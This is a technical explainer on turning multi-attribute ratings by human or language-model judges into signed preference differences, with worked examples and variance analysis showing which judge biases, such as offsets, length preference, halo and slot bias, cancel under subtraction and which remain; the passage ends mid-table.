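# Turning multi-attribute ratings into signed preference differences, and whether judge biases cancel

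## Rating two responses on several attributes and subtracting

A multi-attribute rating scores a response separately on several qualities, such as correctness and conciseness. People who build and test language models often collect these ratings in pairs. A judge rates two responses to the same prompt, and the developer subtracts the second response's ratings from the first's and adds up the differences. The total is positive if the first response scored higher overall and negative if the second did. Many of the errors judges make are systematic, and whether subtraction removes them depends on the kind of error. Subtraction may cancel the effect of a judge who marks everything harshly, but a judge who prefers long answers can reverse the sign of the total.

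### Judges, rubrics and attributes

The judge may be a person or a language model. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) engaged about 1,000 annotators in the United States for *HelpSteer2*, a dataset that NVIDIA released, and at least three of them rated each response. To use a language model instead, a developer gives it the prompt, the response and scoring instructions, then reads the rating from its output.

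Those instructions usually take the form of a rubric, which *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines as a set of criteria with a description of each level of performance. On a five-point scale for correctness, a 5 might be described as "no factual errors" and a 3 as "one error that leaves the main answer intact". The idea comes from educational measurement. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric has one overall grade, an analytic rubric has a grade for each dimension, and an atomic rubric has a set of yes-or-no questions.

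An attribute is one quality that the judge rates on its own. In *HelpSteer2*, annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a five-level scale from 0 to 4. They rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other because Wang and colleagues had found that this made the ratings better calibrated, so that a much better response should get a much higher helpfulness rating. This calibration matters when subtracting one response's rating from the other's.

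### The notation and an example

Call the two responses A and B and number the attributes k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. S(A,k) is the judge's rating of A on attribute k, and S(B,k) is the same judge's rating of B. The attribute difference is

d(k) = S(A,k) − S(B,k).

Each attribute has a weight w(k), which fixes how much it counts. The signed difference is the weighted sum

D = w(1)d(1) + w(2)d(2) + … , or Σ w(k)d(k) for short.

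The preference label is the sign of D. A wins if D is positive, B wins if D is negative, and they tie if D is zero.

Suppose an unbiased judge rates two responses, A and B, from 1 to 5 on four attributes, each with a weight of 1. B is longer and covers more ground than A, but it contains more mistakes.

| Attribute | A | B | d(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Completeness | 3 | 4 | −1 |
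| Clarity | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Conciseness | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Signed difference D | | | +1 |

A wins by one point. These are the true ratings, and any departure from them is the judge's error.

The choice of weights can change which response wins. If completeness counted three times as much as each other attribute, D would be 1 − 3 + 0 + 1 = −1 and B would win, even with the same ratings. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its study of 21 language-model judges on separating the attribute comparisons, which it calls perception, from the weights, which it calls prioritization. It estimates each judge's weights from that judge's overall choices. Its attribute comparisons come from asking which response has more of a quality, rather than from subtracting two ratings as in the table above, but the weighted sum has the same form. Two judges may therefore agree on every d(k) and still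 disagree about the winner because they weight the attributes differently. No method of cancelling bias will resolve that disagreement, because it doesn't come from rating errors.

### What people use signed differences for

One use is training reward models, which give responses numerical scores that developers use to train another language model. Many reward models learn from pairs of responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and attribute ratings can supply those labels. *HelpSteer2* describes two ways to convert ratings into labels, both for direct preference optimization, a related method that trains the language model on such pairs without a separate reward score. The simpler version labels the response with the higher helpfulness rating as chosen, which in the notation above gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and the other four attributes a weight of 0. Wang and colleagues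 discarded ties, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training pairs.

The second version used a weighted sum. A language model wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model rated them on the five attributes. Wang and colleagues then computed a "goodness" score of 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, leaving out complexity and verbosity. They picked the weights that best separated good from bad responses on the prompts of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. For each prompt, the responses with the highest and lowest goodness became the chosen and rejected pair.

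Another use is best-of-n selection, in which a system generates n responses to one prompt and delivers the one that the judge scores highest. That response has a positive D against every other. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), Landesberg points out that the choice depends only on how the judge ranks the responses to a prompt, so a judge can have the wrong absolute level and still choose well. A judge can also get the level about right and choose badly. Suppose four responses have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same high rating. Every D is then zero, so the system picks at random, and the expected quality is about 0.74.

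Developers also rank whole systems this way, by averaging over many prompts. Rao and Callison-Burch scored three research assistants on 65 questions with 931 weighted yes-or-no criteria. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's assistant averaged 0.692 and OpenAI's 0.620, a signed difference of +0.072 in Google's favour. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the difference was +0.039. The sign was the same with both judges, but only the +0.072 difference was statistically significant.

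All of these are derived comparisons, in which the judge rates each response separately and the ratings are then subtracted. In a direct comparison, the judge sees both responses and names the better one, so the label includes no attribute differences. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, ranked nine systems from direct comparisons. Five language models judged 4,000 pairs of responses on which people had already voted, and Han and Kim turned the verdicts into a win rate for each pair of systems and then into a ranking. Agreement with the ranking from human votes ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, depending on the judge, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Averaging over thousands of verdicts evidently does not remove the differences between judges.

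Han and Kim turned wins and losses into a ranking by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies much reward-model training. The model gives every competitor a strength θ and makes the probability that A beats B a logistic function of the difference in strength: P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(A) − θ(B)))). Equal strengths give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 3 about 95%. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Because the predictions depend only on differences, adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change them. As Wang and colleagues note, the rewards from a model trained on pairs can therefore shift by any amount from one prompt to the next, so a reward of 4 on one prompt need not mean a better response than a reward of 2 on another. If the strength of a response is its weighted total rating, then θ(A)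 − θ(B) is D. The example's D of +1 would then mean that A wins about 73% of the time, provided one rating point is worth one unit of strength, which should be estimated from data rather than assumed.

### Subtraction and summation act on different errors

D is the same whether we add or subtract first. A's ratings total 15 and B's total 14, so the difference is again +1. But adding and subtracting affect errors differently, so the matching result doesn't show that the order is unimportant or that biases cancel in the difference.

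Let e(A,k) be the judge's error on attribute k of response A, meaning the rating minus the true quality, and let e(B,k) be the same for response B. Subtracting one response's rating on attribute k from the other's removes whatever the two errors have in common and leaves the rest in the difference. A shared bias, meaning an error that is the same for both responses, therefore disappears, as long as the scale has room to record it equally for both.

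Summing the attribute differences to get D also sums the errors that subtraction left behind, and these may or may not cancel. If the judge's remaining error favours A on clarity and B on completeness, the two errors offset each other in D. If both favour B, they add up, and D is further from the truth than either attribute difference was. Which happens depends on how the judge's errors on different attributes are correlated, and that cannot be determined from the algebra.

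### Kinds of judge error

An offset is a constant amount by which a judge rates too high or too low. Researchers in educational measurement have long called it severity or leniency. It can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models graded the same Brazilian practice essays, and the harshest and most lenient were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale.

A response-linked bias depends on a feature of the response, such as its length or its author. Researchers can test for it by changing the feature while keeping the substance the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports such a test, which used a fixed piece of meaningless padding. The measured verbosity bias was 0.547 for a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

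An idiosyncratic bias is a stable error that one judge makes on one response, or on one system's responses, and that other judges do not share. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, writes each score as the sum of an overall mean, terms for the system that produced the response, the prompt and the judge, a term for each combination of these, and a residual that changes from run to run. The judge term is the offset. The system-by-judge term is idiosyncratic bias towards a system, and more prompts do not shrink it because the judge has the same bias on every prompt. There is no separate term for a preference for length that all judges share. If one system writes longer responses than the others, that preference becomes part of the system term, where it is mixed with real quality.

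Halo occurs when a judge's general impression of a response shifts its ratings on several attributes together. Good responses tend to be good in several ways, so correlated ratings alone don't establish halo. Sunkavalli therefore counts as halo only the correlation among a judge's ratings that real differences in ability don't explain.

Slot bias is a preference for the response shown first, or second, regardless of its content. It can occur only when a judge sees both responses together. The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the results. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) does this with a signed difference of weighted rubric scores.

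Random noise is the variation in a judge's ratings when it rates the same thing more than once. Setting a language model's temperature to 0, which turns off deliberate randomness in its choice of words, does not eliminate this noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a flip rate of about 2.9% across repeated runs for one judge with a fixed version and a temperature of 0. Noise is also easy to miss. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated ratings were byte-for-byte copies because the service between him and the models was returning stored answers, so the noise looked like exactly zero.

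These errors would show up in the example in different ways, or sometimes not at all. The differences below are listed in the order correctness, completeness, clarity, and conciseness.

| Error | What the judge does to the true ratings | Attribute differences | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Rates both responses one point low on everything | (+1, −1, 0, +1) | +1 |
| Response-linked bias | Gives B, the longer response, an extra point on completeness and on clarity | (+1, −2, −1, +1) | −1 |
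| Idiosyncratic bias | Takes a point off A's clarity every time, when no other judge does | (+1, −1, −1, +1) | 0 |
| Halo | Is impressed by A overall and adds a point to its completeness and its clarity | (+1, 0, +1, +1) | +3 |
| Slot bias | Adds a point on completeness and on clarity to whichever response comes first | A first: (+1, 0, +1, +1); B first: (+1, −2, −1, +1) | +3 or −1 |
| Random noise | Gives A's correctness a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next | (+1, −1, 0, +1), then (0, −1, 0, +1) | +1, then 0 |

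Some of the rows are identical. When B is shown first, slot bias produces the same differences as a liking for length, and when A is shown first, it produces the same differences as the halo. One set of ratings is therefore not enough to identify which error a judge has made. Swapping the order exposes slot bias, padding one response exposes a liking for length, adding a second judge exposes an idiosyncratic bias, and rerunning the ratings exposes noise. Unlike the other errors, the offset does not change D.

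## Biases shared by both responses, which subtraction removes

In the example, a judge who marked everything one point too low still gave A a one-point win. A judge may also be harsh on correctness but generous on clarity, or harsher on medical questions than on cooking questions. Subtraction removes these errors too, because they affect both responses equally.

### The cancellation, line by line

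Write t(A,k) for the true quality of response A on attribute k, and split the judge's error e(A,k) into four parts:

S(A,k) = t(A,k) + a + b(k) + g(p) + u(A,k).

Here a is the judge's general offset, b(k) is an extra offset for attribute k, and g(p) is an extra offset for prompt p. The remainder u(A,k) holds random noise and every error that depends on the response itself. The same judge's rating of B, on the same prompt and attribute, is

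S(B,k) = t(B,k) + a + b(k) + g(p) + u(B,k).

Subtracting the second line from the first and pairing like terms gives

d(k) = [t(A,k) − t(B,k)] + [a − a] + [b(k) − b(k)] + [g(p) − g(p)] + [u(A,k) − u(B,k)].

The three middle brackets are zero, which leaves

d(k) = [t(A,k) − t(B,k)] + [u(A,k) − u(B,k)].

The offset b(k) can differ between attributes because each subtraction stays within a single attribute. An offset specific to one attribute on one prompt would also cancel. Since no d(k) contains an offset, neither does D, whatever the weights. The cancellation requires the judge to rate both responses on every attribute. If the judge leaves conciseness blank for B and the developer sums the available ratings, the conciseness offset enters A's total but not B's.

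Attribute-specific offsets occur in practice. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine language models with human raters on a multi-question measure of hate speech. The models differed from the human raters in overall severity and in calibration on individual questions.

Suppose the judge in the example rates correctness and completeness one point too low, clarity one point too high, and conciseness accurately. The offsets are then (−1, −1, +1, 0).

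| Attribute | Offset | A, true → given | B, true → given | d(k), true → given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −1 | 4 → 3 | 3 → 2 | +1 → +1 |
| Completeness | −1 | 3 → 2 | 4 → 3 | −1 → −1 |
| Clarity | +1 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Conciseness | 0 | 4 → 4 | 3 → 3 | +1 → +1 |
| Total | −1 | 15 → 14 | 14 → 13 | +1 → +1 |

Six of the eight ratings are wrong and all four differences are right.

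Subtraction removes a shared offset without anyone having to measure it, which would take correct labels or a second judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) explains that with one judge and one set of instructions, the judge is a constant in the data, so no statistic computed from its scores alone can isolate its contribution. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short answers against checklists of ten claims and credited each answer with 0.46 claims too many on average. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 on its verdicts and 0.5231 on error-free verdicts, so the coefficient did not detect the leniency.

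### When the offset is no longer shared

The proof uses the same a, b(k) and g(p) in both lines, so the same version of the same judge must rate both responses to the same prompt under the same rubric. A developer might save money by reusing last month's rating of A and rating only B now. If the provider has updated the judge in between, this breaks the condition, and D includes any change in the judge's offset.

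Changing the rubric has a similar effect. When Sunkavalli replaced a five-part essay rubric with a single overall grade, the judges' severity on the same essays shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge.

The scale must also have room for the offset. Suppose the judge is accurate except for a leniency of +2 on correctness. A's rating should rise from 4 to 6 and B's from 3 to 5, but the scale stops at 5, so both responses get a 5 and D falls from +1 to 0, a tie. Even knowing the offset, we can't recover A's lead, because subtracting 2 from each rating gives 3 and 3. A very harsh judge can erase differences at the bottom of the scale in the same way.

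Data in *CyclicJudge* (2026) may show a milder version of this. The paper estimates how much judges differ when they score five systems on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations usually scored from 1 to 10. The variance between judges was 0.947 for the Qwen system, which had the lowest mean score (7.13), and between 0.339 and 0.435 for the three systems with means above 8.6. If judges differed only by constant offsets, this variance would be the same for every system. Scores crowded near the top of the scale would produce this pattern, but so would real disagreement about Qwen's responses.

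Whole-number ratings cause a smaller problem even in the middle of the scale, because rounding can turn a shared offset of less than one point into a full-point change in the difference. If A's true quality is 3.4 and B's is 2.6, an unbiased judge who rounds gives both a 3. A judge who is 0.2 points lenient rounds 3.6 to 4 and 2.8 to 3, so A's rating is one point higher than B's.

Measurement researchers deal with limited scales by placing the offset on the odds of a higher rating instead of on the rating itself. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for ratings of summaries with a many-facet Rasch model:

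log[P(x + 1) / P(x)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ(x).

The left side is the log-odds of giving the rating x + 1 rather than x. On the right, θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the judge's severity, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the attribute, and τ(x) is the difficulty of moving up from x to the next rating. When the same judge rates two summaries on the same attribute, subtracting one equation from the other cancels ρ, δ and τ(x), leaving only the difference in θ. The cancellation is exact in log-odds but approximate in rating points.

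Subtraction removes a judge's severity only approximately. Take a five-point scale with thresholds τ of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and two summaries with θ of 0 and 1. A judge with zero severity gives them average ratings of 3.0 and 3.5. A judge who is 3 units more lenient gives them 4.4 and 4.7, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 but keeps its sign. A shift of 3 units is large but plausible, since the severities of the twelve judges in Sunkavalli's audit spanned 2.72 units.

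Some judges also use less of the scale than others, and Sachdeva and Boudol's models differed from people in this way too. If a judge records only half of every true difference, D is halved and the winner is the same. But if the judge halves only the differences on correctness and conciseness, D in the example becomes 0.5 − 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 0. Stretching or squeezing the scale for some attributes has the same effect as changing their weights.

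Yes-or-no ratings behave similarly. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) considers a judge that marks the outputs of two versions of a product as good or bad. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, its errors only rescale the measured difference between them, but if its accuracy depends on the version, the sign of that difference can reverse.

If a judge accepts a good output with probability s and a bad one with probability f, the share it accepts is f + (s − f) × the true share. Subtracting one response's share from the other's removes the f added to both, but the true gap is still multiplied by s − f, which shrinks it. Zhu's judge accepted 99.9% of the claims that were present (s) and 10.4% of those that were absent (f), so s − f is 0.895. If 60% of the claims were present in A and 50% in B, this judge would accept about 64% and 55%, a gap of 9 points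 instead of 10. If it accepted 30% of absent claims in B but still 10.4% in A, B's share would rise to 65% and B would score higher than A.

### How large the offsets are

Sunkavalli's audit shows how large the error that subtraction removes can be. Sunkavalli had twelve judge models from four providers score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on five competencies worth 0 to 200 points each, for a total out of 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The human scores came from essay-correction websites, whose evaluators used the official rubric.

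The most lenient judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and the harshest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. That 219-point gap averages 44 points for each of the five competencies, more than one 40-point step on the rubric. On a second set of essays, in English, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the essay task. Two trained people who marked those essays differed by about 1%.

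All twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores on the Portuguese essays, between .47 and .56. The two judges at the extremes of severity had correlations of .50 and .53. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores changes neither their correlation with the human scores nor the differences between them, so neither measure can reveal severity. The similar correlations also don't show that the judges were good, because correlations near .5 leave plenty of disagreement about which essays were better, although some of it comes from errors in the human scores.

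The offset also changed between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. Three other version changes moved scores by −71, +45 and −19 points. All five shifts were larger than expected by chance under Sunkavalli's permutation test. Because the models ran on a hosted service, the shifts could come from the models or from the software that served them.

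Someone who rescored a class of essays after the Sonnet update would see scores fall by 133 points with no change in the writing. Sunkavalli tested whether such shifts could be detected by rescoring a fixed set of essays with both versions and comparing each essay's two scores. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift required about 100. When two responses are being compared, rating both with the new version avoids the problem.

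### Absolute and relative error

An offset matters when a rating has to reach a fixed pass mark, because the judge's whole error counts. The term for this in generalizability theory, which divides the variance of scores among its sources, is absolute error. Relative error includes only the part that can differ between the things a judge compares, so it leaves out an offset that both responses share.

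Sunkavalli's audit shows how much absolute error can matter when essays are scored against a pass mark. With a threshold of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Estimating Nova Lite's average offset from 100 human-scored essays and correcting for it cut that share to 10%, while wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. The same correction would not change a comparison of two essays, since it adds the same number to both scores.

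Anand uses relative error to compare systems that the same judges score on the same prompts. The formula leaves out the judge, prompt and judge-by-prompt terms because they are equal for both systems. It keeps the system-by-prompt, system-by-judge and three-way terms and the noise between runs, which can still be large. With one judge, one run and 30 prompts, the smallest reliably detectable difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on a five-point range, depending on the set of prompts. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28. Most of those comparisons used other benchmarks, and Anand's panel included a deliberately weak judge, so the detection limits may be too high for many of them.

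We can use Sunkavalli's variance table to calculate how much error cancels when we subtract the scores of two essays on the same prompt. The audit does not report this breakdown, so the last column and the totals below come from adding its published components.

| Source of judge error | Variance | Difference between two essays on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 4,048 | Cancels |
| Judge-by-prompt | 245 | Cancels |
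| Judge-by-essay | 3,471 | Stays |
| Replication (changes between runs) | 1,877 | Stays |
| Total | 9,641 | 4,293 cancels, 5,348 stays |

Subtraction removes about 45% of the judge's error variance. Most of the rest is the judge-by-essay component, which is idiosyncratic bias. That component also includes any halo specific to one judge's view of an essay, because the table describes total scores rather than separate competencies. The judge-by-prompt component is small, so comparing essays on different prompts would add little judge error here, but Landesberg found that 74% of a judge's score variance lay between prompts.

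These percentages measure disagreement within the panel, so a preference that all twelve judges share doesn't count as error. The improvement is smaller when the judges are compared with the human scores. Correcting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays, reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 to 160 points, a reduction of roughly 30% in squared error. The remaining error includes mistakes that the judges share, disagreements peculiar to each judge, and errors in the human scores themselves.

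*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated data to illustrate the difference between offsets and real disagreement. In the simulation, the automated graders score lower than the human graders, and agreement across all graders is worse than chance. Removing each grader's average offset raises agreement substantially, because the graders differ mainly in how high they score overall. The paper models favouritism towards one system as a separate effect, like Anand's system-by-judge term, and this effect remains in the difference between the two responses' scores.

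### Severity that changes with quality

A judge's severity may also depend on the response's quality, in which case the two responses don't share it. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Taken at face value, these differences would shrink the gap between a weak essay and a strong one by 278 points.

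Much of that may be regression to the mean. Human scores contain errors, and the essays with the lowest scores include some that the evaluators marked too low. Even an unbiased judge would tend to score the lowest essays higher than the evaluators did, and the top essays lower. Sunkavalli therefore treats the Portuguese figures as upper bounds.

The English essays allowed a better test because two trained people had scored each one independently. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first person's score and compared each judge's scores with the second person's, so errors in the first score could no longer create the pattern. On two of the four essay tasks, all eleven judges still became harsher as quality rose. The third task didn't show this effect, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, which asked for long narratives.

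Judges' severity varies with quality, but whether they are harsher on better or worse work depends on the task. Where they are harsher on better work, the stronger response still scores higher unless the change in severity exceeds its true lead. But its measured lead is too small, which can change the sign of D if another attribute favours the weaker response. No single correction to a judge's scores fixes this, because the error differs with quality.

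### Why a difference can be less reliable than its ratings

Subtraction removes shared errors, but if the noise in A's rating is independent of the noise in B's, the variance of the noise in the difference is the sum of the two variances. If each of the eight ratings in the example has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the noise in A's total has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise in D has one of 1.41. Since the true D is only +1, B would win about 24% of the time if the noise is normally distributed and the judge doesn't round. Averaging four runs would halve the noise in D and lower that figure to about 8%.

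The Portuguese essays show both effects. The components above give the judge error in a single score a standard deviation of 98 points. For the difference between two essays on one prompt, the standard deviation is 139 points with two different judges and 103 with the same judge, which is still slightly more than for either score alone. Unlimited reruns would lower the 103 only to 83, because they don't reduce the judge-by-essay component.

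Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from true differences rather than error. For a difference between two ratings with equal variances and equal reliabilities, the classical formula is

reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c).

Here r is the reliability of the ratings and c is the correlation between A's and B's ratings across many pairs. If each rating has variance 1, the observed difference has variance 2 − 2c. If the errors in the two ratings are also unrelated, the true difference has variance 2r − 2c. Dividing the true variance by the observed variance gives the formula.

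With reliability r = .80 and a correlation of c = .60 between the two responses' ratings, the reliability of their difference is .20/.40 = .50, so half the variance in the differences is noise. The ratings correlate because some prompts are easy and get two good responses, while others are hard and get two poor ones. Subtraction removes this shared variation but not the noise. If c were zero, the difference would be as reliable as the ratings, at .80, and if c were .70, its reliability would fall to .33.

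This loss is one reason Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, argued against gain scores, which subtract a person's score before some treatment from the score after it. They also objected that a raw difference is systematically related to measurement error, so someone who scores low by bad luck on the first test will appear to improve on the second. They extended the argument to any difference between two variables on a common scale. For most purposes they recommended analysing the two scores directly. For cases that required an estimate of the difference, they preferred one that corrected for error using the reliabilities and other information about the person.

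Their analysis also gives a reason to use the same judge for both responses. Scores from one observer may share errors, and Cronbach and Furby call such scores linked. Linking raises the observed correlation between the two scores but not the correlation between their true values. The reliability formula then needs the correlation between independently observed scores in the numerator and the correlation between linked scores in the denominator. Suppose r is .80 and the correlation is .60 when different judges rate A and B, but .70 when one judge rates both. The reliability of the difference is (.80 − .60)/(1 − .70) = .67 with the same judge, compared with .50 with different judges. Using .70 in both places would give .33 and wrongly make the same-judge comparison look less reliable.

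*Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (Williams and Zimmerman, 1996) includes this point in a broader defence of difference scores. When the two errors are positively correlated, the usual formula understates the reliability of the difference. The paper also shows that equal variances and equal reliabilities are the least favourable assumptions, and that differences become more reliable when one set of scores is more spread out than the other. This often happens in education, where a course may help some students more than others. If two responses are labelled A and B at random, however, their ratings have the same expected spread, so the least favourable case is the normal one, though the correction for shared errors still applies.

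A low reliability can also mean that the responses barely differ. As *Beyond classical metrics* points out, even a perfect measure can have a difference-score reliability near zero if the true differences hardly vary. In a simulation by Zhu that held a judge's error rate at 4.72%, making the answers more varied in quality raised the internal-consistency coefficient used for checklist scores from 0.01 to 0.68. A reliability of .50 for D could therefore come from an inaccurate judge, or from a good judge comparing responses of nearly equal quality.

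## Biases that depend on the response, which subtraction keeps

A judge who likes long answers makes a different error on each response, because the responses differ in length. In the rating formula, errors of this kind sit in the remainder u(A,k). We can split off the part that follows one measurable feature of the response:

u(A,k) = γ(k)x(A) + v(A,k).

Here x(A) is the feature, such as A's length in words, γ(k) is the number of points the judge adds to attribute k for each unit of the feature, and v(A,k) is whatever remains. The same γ(k) applies to B. The offsets cancel as before, and the attribute difference becomes

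d(k) = [t(A,k) − t(B,k)] + γ(k)[x(A) − x(B)] + [v(A,k) − v(B,k)].

The middle term is zero only if the judge has no preference on that attribute or the two responses match on x. Otherwise, the same preference changes the two responses' scores by different amounts.

Suppose that in the example A has 200 words and B has 300, and the judge adds 0.01 points to correctness for every word beyond 200. B's correctness rises from 3 to 4 while A's stays at 4. The attribute difference falls from +1 to 0, and so does D. If the judge started counting at 100 words instead, both ratings would rise by another point and D would still be 0, because that extra point is an ordinary offset.

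With only 250 words, B would gain half a point and A would still lead before rounding. A length preference changes the winner only when it shifts the difference by more than the true lead, so it mostly flips close pairs.

Rerunning the judge doesn't help, because its preference for longer responses is the same on every run. Adding prompts helps if the two systems write the longer response about equally often, since the errors then average out in the comparison of systems, although many individual labels remain wrong. It doesn't help if one system always writes more, because every prompt then adds an error in that system's favour.

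### A judge's bias towards one system

A judge may also favour a system for reasons that no measured feature captures. This is the system-by-judge term in Anand's breakdown of a score, and it limits what a developer can learn from one judge.

Write V(s) for the variance between systems, V(si) for the system-by-prompt variance, V(sj) for the system-by-judge variance, V(sij) for the three-way term and V(e) for the noise between runs. With n(i) prompts, n(j) judges and n(r) runs, the relative error variance of a system's average score is

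V(error) = V(si)/n(i) + V(sj)/n(j) + V(sij)/[n(i)n(j)] + V(e)/[n(i)n(j)n(r)].

Averaging divides each variance component by the number of times it is separately drawn. If one judge rates a thousand prompts, the ratings contain a thousand draws of the system-by-prompt error but only one of that judge's bias, so V(sj) is divided only by the number of judges.

Reliability is V(s)/[V(s) + V(error)]. With one judge and an unlimited number of prompts, every error term except V(sj) vanishes, which leaves a ceiling:

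reliability → V(s)/[V(s) + V(sj)].

The formula follows from standard generalizability theory. Anand's contribution was to measure the ceiling, using 350,000 judgments on a scale from 0 to 5. The systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges rated their responses to prompts from three public benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand chose because it separated systems well.

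| Prompts | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for .80 with 30 prompts, nine → six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | .600 | .798 | 25 → 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | .706 | .829 | 7 → 3 |
| Arena-Hard | .792 | .918 | 2 → 1 |
| Selected set | .746 | .929 | 2 → 1 |

The column headings name the pool of judges a developer might choose from. The larger pool adds a deliberately weak judge, an older model and a second copy of one judge from a different provider to the six current models. Anand treats the result for the six as the main one because few people would choose the other three. With those six, a single judge can reach .80 on every set except MT-Bench, where the ceiling is just below .80 (95% interval .68 to .87).

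A ceiling of .600 means that V(sj) is two-thirds as large as V(s). Using two judges would halve the system-by-judge error and raise the ceiling to .75, and using three would raise it to .82. But the table gives 25 judges for MT-Bench, because the system-by-prompt error is also large with only 30 prompts. Anand puts V(s) at 0.044 and V(si) at 0.286 there, so reliability with 30 prompts could not exceed .82 even with unlimited judges. Adding prompts would reduce the system-by-prompt error but not the system-by-judge error.

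Using infinitely many prompts instead of 30 would therefore lower a single judge's detection limit only from 0.58–1.24 points to 0.40–1.09 points.

The instructions given to the judges also matter. Anand's instructions asked for one overall rating from 0 to 5. When he switched to MT-Bench's original instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, the ceiling rose from .623 to .798 for the same 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges. Since the wording, scale and reference answers all changed at once, we can't tell from this experiment which of them raised the ceiling. Both ceilings are for separate ratings, and the ceiling for direct comparisons in the same study was much higher.

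People have system-specific biases too. On a set of human-rated news summaries, the ratio of V(sj) to V(s) was 0.07 to 0.13 for language models (a ceiling of about .93 to .88), 0.34 for experts (about .75) and 0.67 for crowd workers (about .60). Anand cautions that the data cover only one quality on one dated summarization task, which may make the models look better than they are.

### What a panel of judges cannot average away

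More judges help only to the extent that their biases differ. Suppose judge j adds γ(j) points per unit of length, and the panel's average is γ̄. The bonus for a system whose responses have length x is then

γ(j)x = γ̄x + [γ(j) − γ̄]x.

The second part varies between judges, so it belongs to the system-by-judge term and shrinks as the panel grows. The first part is the same for every judge, so it stays in the system term, where it can increase both V(s) and the reliability. A panel whose judges all liked long answers could therefore look more reliable than one with no length preference.

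Anand's data show signs of a shared component. On the public benchmarks, longer responses to the same prompt tended to get higher ratings, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.25, and length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. On the selected prompts, which state length and format limits, the correlation was −0.004. Anand concludes that the benchmarks partly measure verbosity, but the correlations could also arise because the longer answers were better.

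Self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own model family, explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of the system-by-judge variance, which is the variation in how different judges rate particular systems relative to others.

A panel can also contain fewer independent judges than it appears to. Two copies of the same model from different providers differed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as distinct current models did, so five copies of one model are close to one judge. In a separate panel of open-weight models, judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after Anand adjusted for how much of the scale each judge used.

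A reliable panel may still be wrong. On the news summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from .711 to .959, but agreement with the experts' ranking rose only from .596 to .710, where 1 means an identical order.

### Why comparisons cannot separate quality from bias

If length is the suspected problem, a natural response is to estimate the judge's length preference from its verdicts and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the verdicts alone don't contain the necessary information. They add two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

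log-odds(A preferred) = θ(A) − θ(B) + γ[x(A) − x(B)] + κ.

Here θ is quality, γ is the preference for the feature x, and κ is slot bias, with A shown first. If every response's quality rises by δx, for any number δ, and γ falls by δ, then the quality difference changes by +δ[x(A) − x(B)] and the γ term changes by −δ[x(A) − x(B)]. These changes cancel, so every predicted probability stays the same.

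Suppose B is elaborate (x = 1), A is terse (x = 0), and B wins 73% of the time when the judge sees both orders. That corresponds to a lead of 1 for B, which could have many explanations.

| Explanation | B's true lead | B's bonus for elaboration | B's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better and the judge is unbiased | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The responses are equally good | 0 | +1 | +1 |
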